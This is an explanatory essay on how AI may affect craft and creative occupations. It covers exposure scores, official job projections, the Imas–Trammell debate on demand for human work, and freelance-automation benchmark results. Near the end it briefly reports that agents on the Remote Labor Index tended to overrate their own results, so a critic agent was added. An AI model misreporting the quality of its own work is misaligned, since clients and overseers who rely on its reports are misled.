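Eloundou and colleagues compared their exposure scores with the 2013 automation probabilities. With pay and several other measures of automation held constant, the two were close to unrelated. Moving from a probability of 0 to 1 was associated with only about 0.04 less exposure. The ranking of occupations did not reverse across the whole economy, although some particular occupations show striking reversals.

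The old risk groups have also been of some use as a guide to employment. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, average employment fell by 2.6 per cent between 2019 and 2024 in occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated high risk, and rose by 1.9 per cent in low-risk ones. But the largest fall, 6.3 per cent, was in the medium-risk group, and the pandemic may have affected all of these figures.

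Craft artists are the hardest to classify. They had a very low predicted probability of automation in 2013, and handicraft workers score low on the ILO's index. Yet Singulariki's *Will AI replace Craft Artists?* puts craft artists around the 66th percentile on Microsoft's measure and around the 38th on the ILO's, with about 22 per cent of their tasks exposed. Handicraft workers in wood are near the 12th. A likely reason is that the American occupation includes more designing and selling, while the international one is mostly making. AI could help a potter sketch designs and write her website, but it couldn't help her shape clay at the wheel.

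### What the scores leave out

Eloundou and colleagues stated that manual work was not exposed to language models, even with extra software, "for the time being". That was a reasonable judgement, but the exposure scores don't account for robots. If a furniture factory bought a robot that could sand and varnish chairs, the scores of the people who do this by hand would not change. A tailor who wants to know whether a machine will soon sew a jacket needs evidence about robots.

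Language models could still affect workshops indirectly. People who program computer-controlled machine tools scored 0.419 on Microsoft's measure, the fifth-highest score of any occupation. If AI also made woodcutting machines cheaper to program, factories could afford to make furniture in smaller batches and might take customers from cabinetmakers, even though the cabinetmakers' own exposure would remain as low as before.

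The scores also barely measure whether buyers want a person to do the work. Eloundou and colleagues counted quality as unchanged only if the recipient would not notice or care that a language model had helped. A couple who commissioned a wedding poem might care, in which case the task should score 0. But the raters mostly labelled general work activities without knowing the occupations or customers involved. They probably did not consider cases like the couple's, and poets received one of the highest scores.

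Measures of exposure also leave out demand. Tomlinson and colleagues cite cash machines, which took over a core part of a bank teller's work. The number of tellers still rose, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. The logo designer's exposure is the same whether halving her price triples her orders or raises them by only half.

Averages can also hide the task that determines whether a job survives. Anthropic cites work by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb suggesting that AI may affect employment only once it has reached every task in a job. If they are right, the catalogue designer's studio work, a fifth of her time, could matter more than the rest of her score. The Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges that all five of its sources treat the parts of a job as independent. Coelli and Borland found the same problem with the 2013 probabilities.

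### How exposure compares with official job projections

Official forecasters expect more exposed occupations to grow more slowly, as they should if exposure predicts job losses, but the difference is small. Massenkoff and McCrory compared observed exposure with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for 2024 to 2034 and found that projected growth over the decade was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of extra exposure. At that rate, an occupation with the programmers' 75 per cent exposure would grow 4.5 points less than one with no exposure. The scores from Eloundou and colleagues alone did not correlate with the projections.

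The agreement is weak evidence for Anthropic's measure, partly because the measure and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections both draw on the scores from Eloundou and colleagues. Observed exposure starts from those scores, and the Bureau used them, along with an older set, to choose which occupations to examine for effects of AI. Anthropic treats the agreement as some validation because the Bureau's forecasters worked independently, which is not entirely true. The shared scores cannot explain all of the agreement, since they do not track the projections on their own.

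The small effect is not reassuring either, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics generally assumes the future will resemble the past and adjusts for new technology only where it finds convincing evidence. A forecaster this cautious would predict only a weak link between exposure and growth even if AI were about to have large effects. When Anthropic looked at a US government survey of workers instead of forecasts, it found no clear rise in unemployment in exposed occupations and tentative signs of slower hiring among young workers.

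Occupations with similar exposure can have very different projections. The Bureau rates both customer service representatives and web developers as very highly exposed. According to TechInformed, the Bureau's newer projections, for 2025 to 2035, have employment falling by 5 per cent for customer service representatives and growing by nearly 4 per cent for web developers, about the same as for all occupations. Employment in computing and mathematical occupations as a whole is projected to grow by 7 per cent, partly because the Bureau expects demand for AI systems to create work for the people who build them. But the Bureau counts computer programmers separately from software developers, and an earlier set of projections, also reported by TechInformed, has programmers' employment falling by 6 per cent from its 2024 level.

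## The view that demand will shift towards goods made by people

Exposure scores take little account of what buyers want. Some economists think buyers' preferences could matter more than what machines can do. They expect people to keep plenty of work even if machines do it equally well, because customers will pay for things that a person made or did. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, gives the most detailed version of this argument in *What will be scarce?* (2026).

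In Imas's account, people once knew the weaver who made their shirts and the baker who made their bread, but factories split this work into standard steps and buyers stopped caring who did it. Imas asks what would happen if AI completed this process and machines could make nearly all standard goods very cheaply. Falling prices would make people richer in real terms, even on the same pay. Richer people spend a larger share of their money on things they value partly for who made or provided them, such as a bespoke suit or a good teacher, so spending would shift towards these things. Jobs would shift too, because a firm that automated this work would remove part of what its customers were paying for.

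Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector. It includes care, teaching, therapy, hospitality and live performance, along with some craft work such as tailoring and brewing. He cites farming as a precedent. It employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent today. Machines made food cheap, but people can only eat so much, so they spent the savings on other things, and workers moved to factories and later to services.

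His present-day example is Starbucks, which tried to run its cafés with fewer workers and more automation, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop. This is only one company, and its chief executive credited ceramic cups and better seats as well as handwritten notes. If customers stay longer because the seats are comfortable, that isn't evidence that they prefer human baristas.

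Imas claims that spending and employment in rich countries will move towards the relational sector, and that this sector will remain a substantial part of the economy. He does not claim that the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers instead of owners of capital, will rise, and he thinks it may well fall. He expects the argument to fit rich countries best because rising incomes there can pay for the change. Many poorer countries have built their economies on making standard goods for rich ones. A garment worker in one of them could lose her job to a machine and have no local customers who can afford handmade clothes.

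Even in a rich country, the gains have to reach people who will spend them. In an earlier essay, Imas showed that an economy could shrink if machines replaced most workers and the machines' owners already had everything they wanted. He thinks demand for relational goods makes this less likely, because the owners would keep finding things to buy. Cabinetmakers might then have work, but mostly from a few very rich clients.

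### When factory goods get cheaper

Cheaper factory goods can change how much people spend on handmade ones by making handmade goods relatively more expensive (the price effect) and by leaving buyers better off (the income effect).

The price effect is the basis of Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol. Violinists take as long to play a Schubert quartet as they did a century ago. But as machines raise productivity and pay in other industries, concert halls have to pay violinists more to keep them, and tickets become expensive compared with factory goods. This is a problem for concert halls, but Imas sees it as an advantage for workers, because a growing share of spending goes to musicians if audiences keep coming.

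Whether demand shifts towards goods made by people depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between two goods when their relative price changes. Suppose a household spends 80 on factory goods and 20 on handmade ones, and factory prices fall to a quarter of their old level while its income and the price of handmade goods stay the same. If it always buys the two in fixed proportions, its old basket now costs 40, with 20 going to each kind, so it can afford two and a half times as much of both. It then spends 50 on each, and the handmade share of its spending rises from 20 to 50 per cent.

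Most households would be more flexible than that. If the elasticity of substitution is a constant σ, and being richer does not in itself change the household's tastes, then:

handmade spending / factory spending = (20 / 80) × 4^(1 − σ)

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Handmade share of spending | Change in quantity of handmade goods bought |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 50% | +150% |
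| 0.5 | 33% | +67% |
| 1 | 20% | None |
| 2 | 6% | −71% |

A potter's hours would change as shown in the last column, because each bowl still takes her as long to make. Cheap factory crockery could therefore more than double her work or eliminate most of it.

The right value of σ depends on what her bowls compete with. It is probably low between broad categories such as food and education, because cheaper bread can't replace a teacher. But a factory bowl is as useful as a handmade one, so many buyers will switch if the price gap grows, though a collector who wants a particular potter's work will not. The price effect therefore helps makers whose customers want their work specifically and hurts those who sell ordinary tableware.

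### When buyers get richer

Imas puts more weight on the income effect. His main evidence comes from Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, who studied why workers in developing economies move from farming to manufacturing and then to services. In their demand system, a household divides its spending between any two goods, *i* and *j*, like this:

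spending on *i* / spending on *j* = *k* × (*pᵢ* / *pⱼ*)^(1 − σ) × *C*^((1 − σ)(εᵢ − εⱼ))

Here *k* reflects the household's tastes, the *p*s are prices, and *C* is the household's real consumption, or how well off it is after allowing for prices. Each good has its own ε, which governs how demand for it changes as the household gets richer. The term with the prices is the price effect, and the term with *C* is the income effect. In this model the income effect continues at any level of income, whereas in some older models it fades as people grow rich.

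For the household above, suppose that σ is 0.5 and that ε is 2 for handmade goods and 1 for factory goods. Handmade goods then start with an income elasticity of about 1.3. When factory prices fall to a quarter of their original level, the price effect alone raises the handmade share from 20 to 33 per cent. The household's real consumption also roughly doubles, which raises the share to 42 per cent.

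If σ is 2 instead, with the same initial income elasticity, the handmade share falls to 9 per cent, compared with 6 per cent without the income effect. A taste for handmade goods that grows with income is therefore not enough to protect a potter whose customers will readily accept factory bowls.

Comin and colleagues estimated their model with postwar data from 39 countries and found that income effects were by far the larger force. Imas puts the contribution of income effects at over 75 per cent. In their June 2020 draft, Comin and colleagues put it at over 73 per cent of the shift in employment that the model predicts within countries. For the shift between farming and manufacturing, the figure is 98 per cent.

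Other economists have found a smaller role for income. Comin and colleagues acknowledge that Timo Boppart, using a different model of demand, found that incomes and prices contributed about equally. *Structural Change at a Disaggregated Level* explains without an income effect a pattern that seems to require one: Americans bought relatively more services even as services became relatively more expensive. It does this by separating the service industries with fast productivity growth from the rest.

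A bigger problem with applying these results to craft is that the main estimates by Comin and colleagues cover only three broad sectors. For the average American household in their data, the income elasticity was 1.20 for services, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 0.37 for agricultural goods. Services include insurance and phone contracts as well as teaching. A handmade bowl presumably counts as a manufactured good, and the share of spending that goes to manufactured goods falls as Americans get richer. When Comin and colleagues divided the economy more finely, they found that income elasticities varied substantially within manufacturing and within services. The elasticity for handmade bowls could therefore be well above the average for manufactured goods, or below it.

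A good can also stop being a luxury. Comin and colleagues estimate that in 2000 manufactured goods had an income elasticity of 1.15 in Tanzania and 0.95 in the Netherlands. In their model, a good's income elasticity depends on what else people are buying. Even if handmade furniture is a luxury today, it might take a shrinking share of spending in a much richer country.

The growth of services may also have had little to do with a preference for human workers. Machines could not teach a class or cut hair, so people who wanted more of these services had to hire someone. Struck and Velic (2019), in *Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences*, explain labour's lasting share of income by a shift in demand towards more sophisticated goods as machines take over tasks. If that is why people kept their jobs, the shift could stop protecting those jobs once AI can make sophisticated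 goods too. Imas's argument holds only if customers would still prefer a person at that point.

### What rich households spend their money on

Imas also looks at how rich households spend today. In the 2022 US Consumer Expenditure Survey, the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth. The gap was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. These categories are only a rough guide to demand for human work, because entertainment includes televisions as well as concerts.

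Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, measured labour more directly. For each good and service, he calculated how much of its value went to workers, including those at suppliers, and matched the results to household spending. In his 2018 draft, which uses data on about 92,000 American households, the share of spending that went to workers was 6 to 8 percentage points higher for households at the 90th income percentile than for those at the 10th.

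This is good evidence that economic growth raises demand for labour-intensive goods, but Hubmer also found that the replacement of workers by machines can outweigh this effect. Until the early 1980s, the two roughly cancelled out, so the labour share stayed stable. Then equipment prices began to fall faster, and the labour share fell by 5.3 percentage points between 1982 and 2007, even though Americans were getting richer. Imas accepts this, which is one reason he makes no promise about the labour share.

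Hubmer's measure also counts all labour, whether or not customers care that a person does it. A hotel bookkeeper's wages count as much as a receptionist's, although few guests would pay extra for a human bookkeeper. If AI takes over much of the bookkeeping, hotels could become less labour-intensive while rich people continue to stay in them.

The jobs that higher incomes support don't have to be skilled trades either. *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* (2026) finds that as people get richer, they spend more on sectors that rely heavily on high-skilled and low-skilled occupations. The paper estimates that this shift in spending explains 26 per cent of the increase in high-skilled workers' share of hours in the United States between 1980 and 2016, and 51 per cent of the increase for low-skilled workers. Economists usually class skilled manual trades, such as cabinetmaking, as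 middle-skilled, so the finding is less encouraging for those trades than for low-skilled work such as hotel cleaning.

### Why demand might not run out

Imas thinks demand for handmade goods will keep growing because people want things that others want and cannot have, as well as things that are useful. He takes this idea from the French thinker René Girard, who called it mimetic desire, and finds older versions in Hobbes and Rousseau. If people wanted handmade goods only for their usefulness, demand would soon level off, because someone with six good soup bowls has little use for a seventh.

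The desire is hard to satisfy because people compare what they own with what others own. If everyone on a street owns a handmade table, the person who bought the first one may start to want something rarer. Imas gives the example of an expensive Armani suit, which people buy for its exclusivity rather than its warmth. Machines could copy the cut and cloth, but the suit feels exclusive partly because people tailored it. He argues that AI makes a product feel easy to reproduce, and supports this with his own pricing experiments.

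The theory explains why rich people never seem to run out of things to buy, but it is less convincing as a reason to expect more jobs for makers. People can compete for status with things that need very little labour, such as a beach house or a limited-edition factory-made watch. Imas himself notes that land and other scarce resources may absorb a great deal of income.

Exclusivity can also raise prices without creating work. If a collector who used to pay a famous potter £500 for a bowl now pays £5,000, spending has risen tenfold, but the potter is still making the same number of bowls. Making ten times as many would destroy the rarity the collector is paying for. Jobs would increase only if buyers wanted pieces by thousands of potters, most of them unknown to the buyers.

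Exclusivity is easier to fake than authorship. The policy researcher Seb Krier, whom Imas quotes, argues that provenance, the history of who made a thing and where it came from, will remain scarce even when goods are abundant. A machine might copy a potter's bowl perfectly, but the potter would not have made the copy. This protects her only if buyers care about the difference and can check it.

### Older versions of the idea

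In 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, the Harvard economist Lawrence Katz discussed an "artisan economy" in *Get a liberal arts B.A., not a business B.A*, an interview with the American broadcaster PBS. He defined artisans broadly as people who bring personal flair to their whole job. They could be carpenters, caterers, plumbers or home health aides. He hoped such work would replace some of the middle-class jobs that computers and outsourcing had destroyed, and expected new technology to help, for example by letting a carpenter customise kitchen cabinets for each client.

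Katz's argument rests partly on ability. The carpenter in his example earns more because he works out what each client wants and then designs it, and AI may learn to do both. A client who only wants a cabinet that fits an awkward corner has no reason to object to AI doing this. Katz partly anticipated the problem, since he thought computers might be telling contractors what to do in 20 or 30 years. He replied "I always worry" when the interviewer asked whether he was making up a solution to an intractable problem.

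Adam Ozimek, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, is more optimistic. His February 2026 essay, *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, looks at jobs that existing machines could have taken. The player piano dates from 1895, yet hotels and bars still hire pianists. The United States has more than 200,000 musicians and composers, more than at any time since 1850. Restaurants began using tablets for ordering and payment more than a decade ago, but 1.9 million Americans still work as waiters.

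These examples show that a job can continue after the invention of a machine that might have replaced it, but they don't show that demand for work done by people grows with income. One of Ozimek's readers pointed out that the American population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900 while the number of musicians has grown only two and a half times, so there are about half as many musicians per head. Waiters are also a poor example because a tablet cannot do their whole job, which includes carrying plates.

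Ozimek calls the human touch a "normal good", meaning that people buy more of it as their incomes rise, though he admits that evidence is hard to find. His claim is much weaker than Imas's, because a normal good needs only an income elasticity above zero. Musicians could sell more as people got richer and still receive a smaller share of total spending.

In the Economic Innovation Group's podcast about the essay, *A Reason for Optimism in a New Age of Automation* (2026), the host Cardiff Garcia introduced the subject as what AI "cannot do, by definition". He is right that software can't be a person, but that doesn't determine how many human workers customers will pay for. Ozimek acknowledges that craft fairs remain popular while factories make the vast majority of furniture.

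### How far the argument covers craft

Most of the jobs Imas has in mind are not craft jobs. He counts nearly 50 million American jobs in education, care, hospitality, therapy and various local services. His list of jobs likely to last includes bespoke tailors and craft brewers, but also nurses, teachers and childcare workers, who are far more numerous. The relational sector could therefore grow for decades even as the number of potters fell.

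Care and craft also differ in whether the customer usually meets the worker. A nurse treats patients in person, and the nurse's attention is part of the treatment. People who buy a bowl usually don't meet the potter. They can enjoy knowing that someone made it by hand, but they can also enjoy the bowl without thinking about that. Tailors are closer to nurses in this respect, because they measure their customers and fit the suit in person.

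Imas thinks performers are a misleading example too. In a podcast interview, Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, he preferred the example of doctors, suggesting that AI might do all of a doctor's paperwork while patients still paid more to hear a diagnosis from a person. By the same logic, a tailor could leave the cutting and sewing to machines and keep the fittings. She would still have a relational job, but each suit would take much less of her time, so the trade would need many more customers to employ as many tailors.

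For work sold in digital form, the argument may apply to a novelist with loyal readers or an illustrator whose style people recognise, but probably not to someone who writes product descriptions. It applies even less to software developers, since hardly anyone who uses a banking app knows who wrote it.

For handmade objects, the argument holds only if the income elasticity of demand is well above one and buyers do not switch to factory goods as the price gap widens. Neither Comin and colleagues nor Hubmer estimated income or substitution elasticities for craft. Hubmer warns that the demand system Comin and colleagues used does not suit narrow categories of goods, because it links the two elasticities in a way that is inconsistent with his data. The household example above may therefore be a poor guide to the market for bowls.

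Imas told Patel that economists lack data on consumer demand elasticities and on which jobs are relational. He proposed asking people how much more they would pay to keep a person in each part of a service. He also conceded that the shift might never come if machines keep producing new things to buy, as the economist Philip Trammell expects. Imas argues that most customers of the artisans whom factories replaced were too poor to turn down cheaper goods, and he predicts that richer customers will choose differently.

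## The view that goods made by people will stay a small part of spending

Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, thinks new machine-made products will keep human work to a small part of what people buy. He makes the case in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, which the research organisation Forethought published in March 2026.

Trammell considers a future in which machines can do everything people can. Workers would then be needed only for what he calls human-intrinsic goods, which by their nature require a person, such as a concert by human performers. The labour share would therefore depend on how much of total spending went to these goods. Trammell expects the labour share to fall towards zero in the long run, though more slowly than if nobody cared whether a person or a machine did the work. Wages could still rise, because workers can earn more while receiving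 a smaller share of total income if that income grows fast enough.

### The case Trammell grants

Trammell begins with an example that favours Imas. Suppose people buy only machine-made goods, in quantity K, and human work, in quantity L. Their utility, or satisfaction, is:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

These buyers can get up to 10 units of utility from machine goods and at most 1 more from human work, so they could live well without any human work.

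What they pay for each good depends on its marginal utility, the extra satisfaction from one more unit. This is 10e^(−K) for machine goods and e^(−L) for human work. Prices have to be in the same proportion, because otherwise buyers would gain by switching from one good to the other. Spending on each good is therefore proportional to its marginal utility times its quantity. Machines can multiply but the number of workers per person cannot, so L stays at 1:

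| Machine goods (K) | Spending on machine goods (10e^(−K) × K) | Spending on human work (e^(−1) × 1) | Labour's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 99% |

When K rises from 1 to 10, an extra machine-made good becomes worth about 8,000 times less to the buyer. Its price falls sharply relative to the price of human work, and nearly all spending goes to workers.

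Human work is also a luxury in this example. When K is 5, people with less than about 38 per cent of the average budget buy none of it. Someone with an average budget spends about half on it, and someone extremely rich about five-sixths. Trammell thinks economists tend to overlook this possibility because their models usually treat all goods as a single "output" and assume that nothing is a luxury.

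The result depends on the ceiling of 10. If the utility of machine goods were 10 ln K, it would have no ceiling. Each doubling of K would halve the marginal utility, so spending on machine goods would stay constant. Labour's share would be about 3.5 per cent however much the machines produced.

### New machine-made goods

Nearly all spending today goes on things other than songs, though an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same argument to predict that songs would come to dominate spending. The economist could have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, while a song would take as much singing as ever. Trammell's main explanation for why this didn't happen is that people invented goods such as cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

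He represents these inventions by letting the ceiling on utility, N, rise over time:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Suppose N and K are both 10 and L is 1, which gives labour 9 per cent of spending. If machines then make ten times as much and nobody invents anything, labour's share rises to 99 per cent. If inventions also raise the ceiling tenfold, labour's share falls to 1 per cent. The ceiling only has to triple for the share to stay at 9 per cent. Invention could therefore grow much more slowly than production and still keep the share of spending on human work low.

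One weakness of the Mongolian example is that a recording can reach millions, while a singer in the year 1000 could perform only for people within earshot. People may therefore hear far more singing than they used to without spending a larger share of their income on it. A potter who makes every pot by hand cannot multiply her output in this way.

Trammell cites the current size of the American arts, entertainment and recreation sector, which accounts for 1.1 per cent of GDP. That is slightly less than mining, at 1.2 per cent. The sector's wages account for less than 0.6 per cent of GDP.

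He also compares human work to Coca-Cola. Americans drink far more soda than they did a century ago, yet Coca-Cola Original's share of US soda sales has fallen from over 50 per cent in 1940 to under 20 per cent. Companies kept introducing new drinks, and each won over some of Coke's customers. If 7Up had been the only alternative, people would have grown tired of it and paid ever more for Coke. Coca-Cola could even limit its supply to keep profits high, which workers as a whole cannot do.

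The comparison suits handmade bowls quite well, because many buyers want an attractive bowl and will consider any new kind, including machine-made ones. It suits nursing and teaching less well, and Trammell accepts that labour has been the main exception to the pattern. But he thinks this is because machines could not match human minds and hands. Once they can, he thinks being human will be workers' only advantage, and will protect them about as well as a famous name protects champagne. He accepts that chess and football may be different, because audiences want to watch human players.

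Trammell finds some support in Hubmer's work, which showed technology reducing the labour share even as richer households favoured labour-intensive goods. Trammell thinks this happened partly because new products needed less labour than the ones they replaced. This is his own interpretation, since Hubmer's model has a fixed list of 362 goods and cannot separate new products from old ones.

### Human work takes up time

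People may turn down human work even when it is free, if enjoying it takes time away from something better. Trammell thinks a rich passenger who prefers a driverless Waymo would not take an Uber with a human driver at any price. People might give up human performers for far more absorbing machine-made entertainment, just as they gave up horses for cars.

To show this, he changes the utility function so that L is the fraction of a person's time spent on human-intrinsic goods and N is the quality of machine-made ones:

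u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

Spending all one's time on human work gives a utility of 1, and spending it all on machine goods gives N(1 − e^(−K)). Once N(1 − e^(−K)) is above 1, the best choice is to spend no time on human work.

The switch is this abrupt only because, in the formula, the hundredth hour of an activity is as enjoyable as the first. People who spend six evenings a week on machine-made entertainment may still want to spend the seventh at a concert.

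The argument is also weaker for craft than for live services. A cabinetmaker may spend two months on a table, but eating at it takes no longer than eating at a factory table. The handmade table does take up space, though, and Trammell points out that another table in its place could be more comfortable or more beautiful. Some buyers will still prefer the handmade one, especially if the difference in comfort is small. Makers could try to avoid the trade-off by adding a human touch to machine-made goods, but Trammell doubts that people would care much about a jumper with a single human stitch.

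### What else could absorb the money

Imas acknowledges that things other than human work will also stay scarce. Rich people can bid up the price of natural beaches, historical artefacts and cleared flight paths for private jets.

Other goods stay valuable because people use them to compete. If two companies sue each other and the one with more legal help usually wins, cheaper legal software may just lead both to buy more of it. Military equipment and marketing can work the same way. Trammell thinks the natural assumption is that such goods keep a constant share of spending as they become more plentiful. That would stop labour's share from approaching 100 per cent but would not push it to zero. People might also never feel they had enough for some other purposes, such as living longer or giving to charity.

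Trammell also disputes the idea that competition for status will keep people buying handmade goods. The rich can compete by owning sports teams, racehorses and companies, or by having the largest fortune. People who compete by investing keep their wealth and earn a return on it, unlike those who spend it on a lavish entourage, so over time they would own more of the world's wealth. If machines could build other machines without human help, little of that investment would go to workers.

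Trammell and Imas discussed this view on Patel's podcast in June 2026. Patel observed that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares. Imas replied that rich industrialists have historically spent their fortunes eventually, for example on libraries, and that investing would become less attractive once people had enough of what machines make. Trammell thought great fortunes had failed to take over the economy mainly because heirs squandered them or foundations gave them away, both of which owners who lived much longer could avoid.

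### Where the jobs go and how much workers get

The exchange had begun in the comments under Imas's essay, where Trammell wrote that ever since the Dark Ages, the rich have spent a larger share of their money on human-intrinsic goods than the poor. People today are hundreds of times richer than they were then, but the share they spend on human performers is still close to zero. He concluded that the spending of today's billionaires is a poor guide to what ordinary people will buy when they are equally rich, because by then there will be new things to buy.

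Imas answered that performers are the wrong group to look at, because the relational sector is much broader. Trammell agreed that if medicine and coffee shops count as partly relational, the share of spending on relational goods may have risen a lot.

Imas also argued that the medieval rich had no cheap factory goods to choose from, but today's rich have them and still buy handmade clothes and art. This is good evidence that some people prefer handmade goods to the machine-made ones now on sale, but it doesn't address Trammell's point about products that nobody has invented yet.

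Imas and Trammell disagree partly because they ask different questions. Imas is mainly interested in where jobs will go, and Trammell in how large the labour share will be. Suppose national income is 100 and workers receive 60 of it, including 20 for relational work. Income then grows to 1,000, and workers receive 200, all for relational work. Every job is now in the relational sector and workers earn more than three times as much in total, but the labour share has fallen from 60 to 20 per cent.

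Both economists could accept that outcome as a description of the next few decades, but beyond that Imas expects labour to remain a substantial part of the economy, while Trammell expects its share to keep shrinking. When Trammell pressed him on this, Imas acknowledged that his essay had overstated the difference between their questions.

For a potter, the labour share matters less than how much people spend on pots. Handmade goods could fall from 1 per cent of spending to half a per cent while the economy grew tenfold, and makers would still take in five times as much money. Whether that supported more potters would depend on how much of the increase went into higher prices.

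### Whether people tire of machine-made goods

The main dispute is whether new machine-made goods will arrive faster than people tire of the old ones. If they do, and human work does not expand in the same way, even Imas accepts that labour's share would fall to zero. Trammell expects this but said either outcome was possible.

The history of computing offers evidence for both sides. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, yet computing's share of the economy has fallen, according to work by the economist Chad Jones that Patel cited. Trammell's "pessimistic framing" of Moore's law was that the value of computation halves every 18 months because people run out of uses for it. Imas's argument depends on buyers behaving this way. AI has recently had the opposite effect. Patel said that an H100, a chip used to run AI models, cost more to rent than it had three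 years earlier, even though better chips had come out, because better models had made computing power more valuable.

The data Imas wants on consumer demand would help to settle this, but Patel pointed out that nobody can collect data on demand for products that do not exist yet. Researchers could instead compare households with the same real income in different decades. If Trammell is right, the later households, with more products to choose from, should spend a smaller share on work that they want a person to do. Researchers would have to separate that work from jobs that people did only because no machine could, and ordinary spending surveys do not separate the two.

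Even a good historical comparison would have limits, because no product has yet been fully automated. Trammell noted that about half the value of American computers and electronics still goes to workers, including those at suppliers. New gadgets have therefore always created some work for people, which may not be true of the fully automated products he has in mind.

### Whether a few rich buyers could employ everyone else

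Several readers of Imas's essay objected that if AI enriches a small group of owners and most other people lose their wages, there may be too few customers for handmade goods and personal services. One reader expected something close to servitude, with most people competing to serve the few who could pay.

Wealth is already concentrated enough to make this a serious concern. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. If most income came from owning capital, incomes would become at least as unequal as wealth is now, unless governments redistributed them.

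Suppose one household in a hundred received nearly all the income. To keep everyone else in work, each of these households would have to spend enough to employ the members of 99 others. It might want tutors, cooks and a tailor, but it would not have time to use that many services or space for that much handmade furniture.

People without capital could also work for each other. A teacher could buy a suit from a tailor whose children she taught. Both would buy machine-made goods from the machines' owners too, but if those goods were very cheap, they could pay for them by selling the owners only a little work. Most makers may therefore be more at risk of earning little compared with the owners than of having no customers at all. Trammell also allows that a few top entertainers could keep the labour share from reaching zero while typical wages dwindled as a share of the economy. The same could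 happen in craft if collectors paid enormous sums to a handful of famous potters.

Other economists doubt that ordinary wages will become so unimportant. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argued that labour's share of income reaches zero only under extreme conditions. Either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or returns must always stay high enough to keep capital growing without limit. He thought capital's share might rise to 60 or 70 per cent and stop. Rapid progress makes AI equipment obsolete sooner, so investors need higher returns to keep buying it. His argument also depends on demand for capital weakening as capital accumulates. If AI kept inventing valuable new uses for machines, as Trammell expects, returns might stay high for much longer.

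Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* argues that many of the hundreds of millions of people who are neither artisans nor caregivers will keep fairly ordinary jobs, because employers cannot cheaply separate the tasks AI does well from the rest. Travel agents are a mixed precedent. Their employment in the United States is more than 60 per cent below its peak around 2000, but average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025. The agents who remained moved into planning more expensive trips. If enough office workers keep decent wages, cabinetmakers will not have to depend on the very rich. Cabinetmakers need a broad market more than tutors or cooks do, because even a wealthy household buys a dining table only once in many years.

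## Whether machines can now do creative and craft work

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks largely unsupervised, now do much creative work, although nobody has written good taste into code, which Frey and Osborne thought would be necessary. On a varied set of freelance projects, the best agent matches the professional's result about two times in five, up from one in forty a year earlier. Craft work is harder to judge because the machines that make most furniture, cloth and crockery don't work the way a person does.

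### A test made of freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of work done on a computer. The researchers, mostly from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected 240 projects, mainly by buying past work from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects include animation, graphic design, architecture, product design, music and game development. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few took more than 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

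An agent receives the client's brief and any accompanying files, and must return finished work. Three evaluators compare the result with what the freelancer delivered and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well as the freelancer. Work that falls just short gets no partial credit.

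Mazeika and colleagues first tried scoring each project against a detailed checklist. This often failed for design, because an agent could satisfy the checklist and still produce work below professional standard, so they asked evaluators for an overall judgement instead. Their experience supports Frey and Osborne's claim that quality is hard to specify.

### From six projects to ninety-nine

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, completed 99. The scores in between come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*:

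| Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better models explain only part of the rise. In the first round, agents spent an average of $2.34 on each project and never more than $30. By the time the Center for AI Safety tested Fable 5, it allowed up to 24 hours and $150 per project, and supplied more than 30 professional programs for design, video, music and other work. It also added a second agent to criticise the first one's work, because agents tended to overrate their own results. The higher scores are still the relevant ones for freelancers, who compete with the model, its tools and its budget together.

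The budget affects whether a client would save money. If Fable 5 had used its full $150 on every attempt, each success would have cost about $950, well above the $633 average for a project done by a person. Actual spending was presumably lower, but a client whose agent fails still has to pay for the attempt, spot the failure and hire someone anyway.

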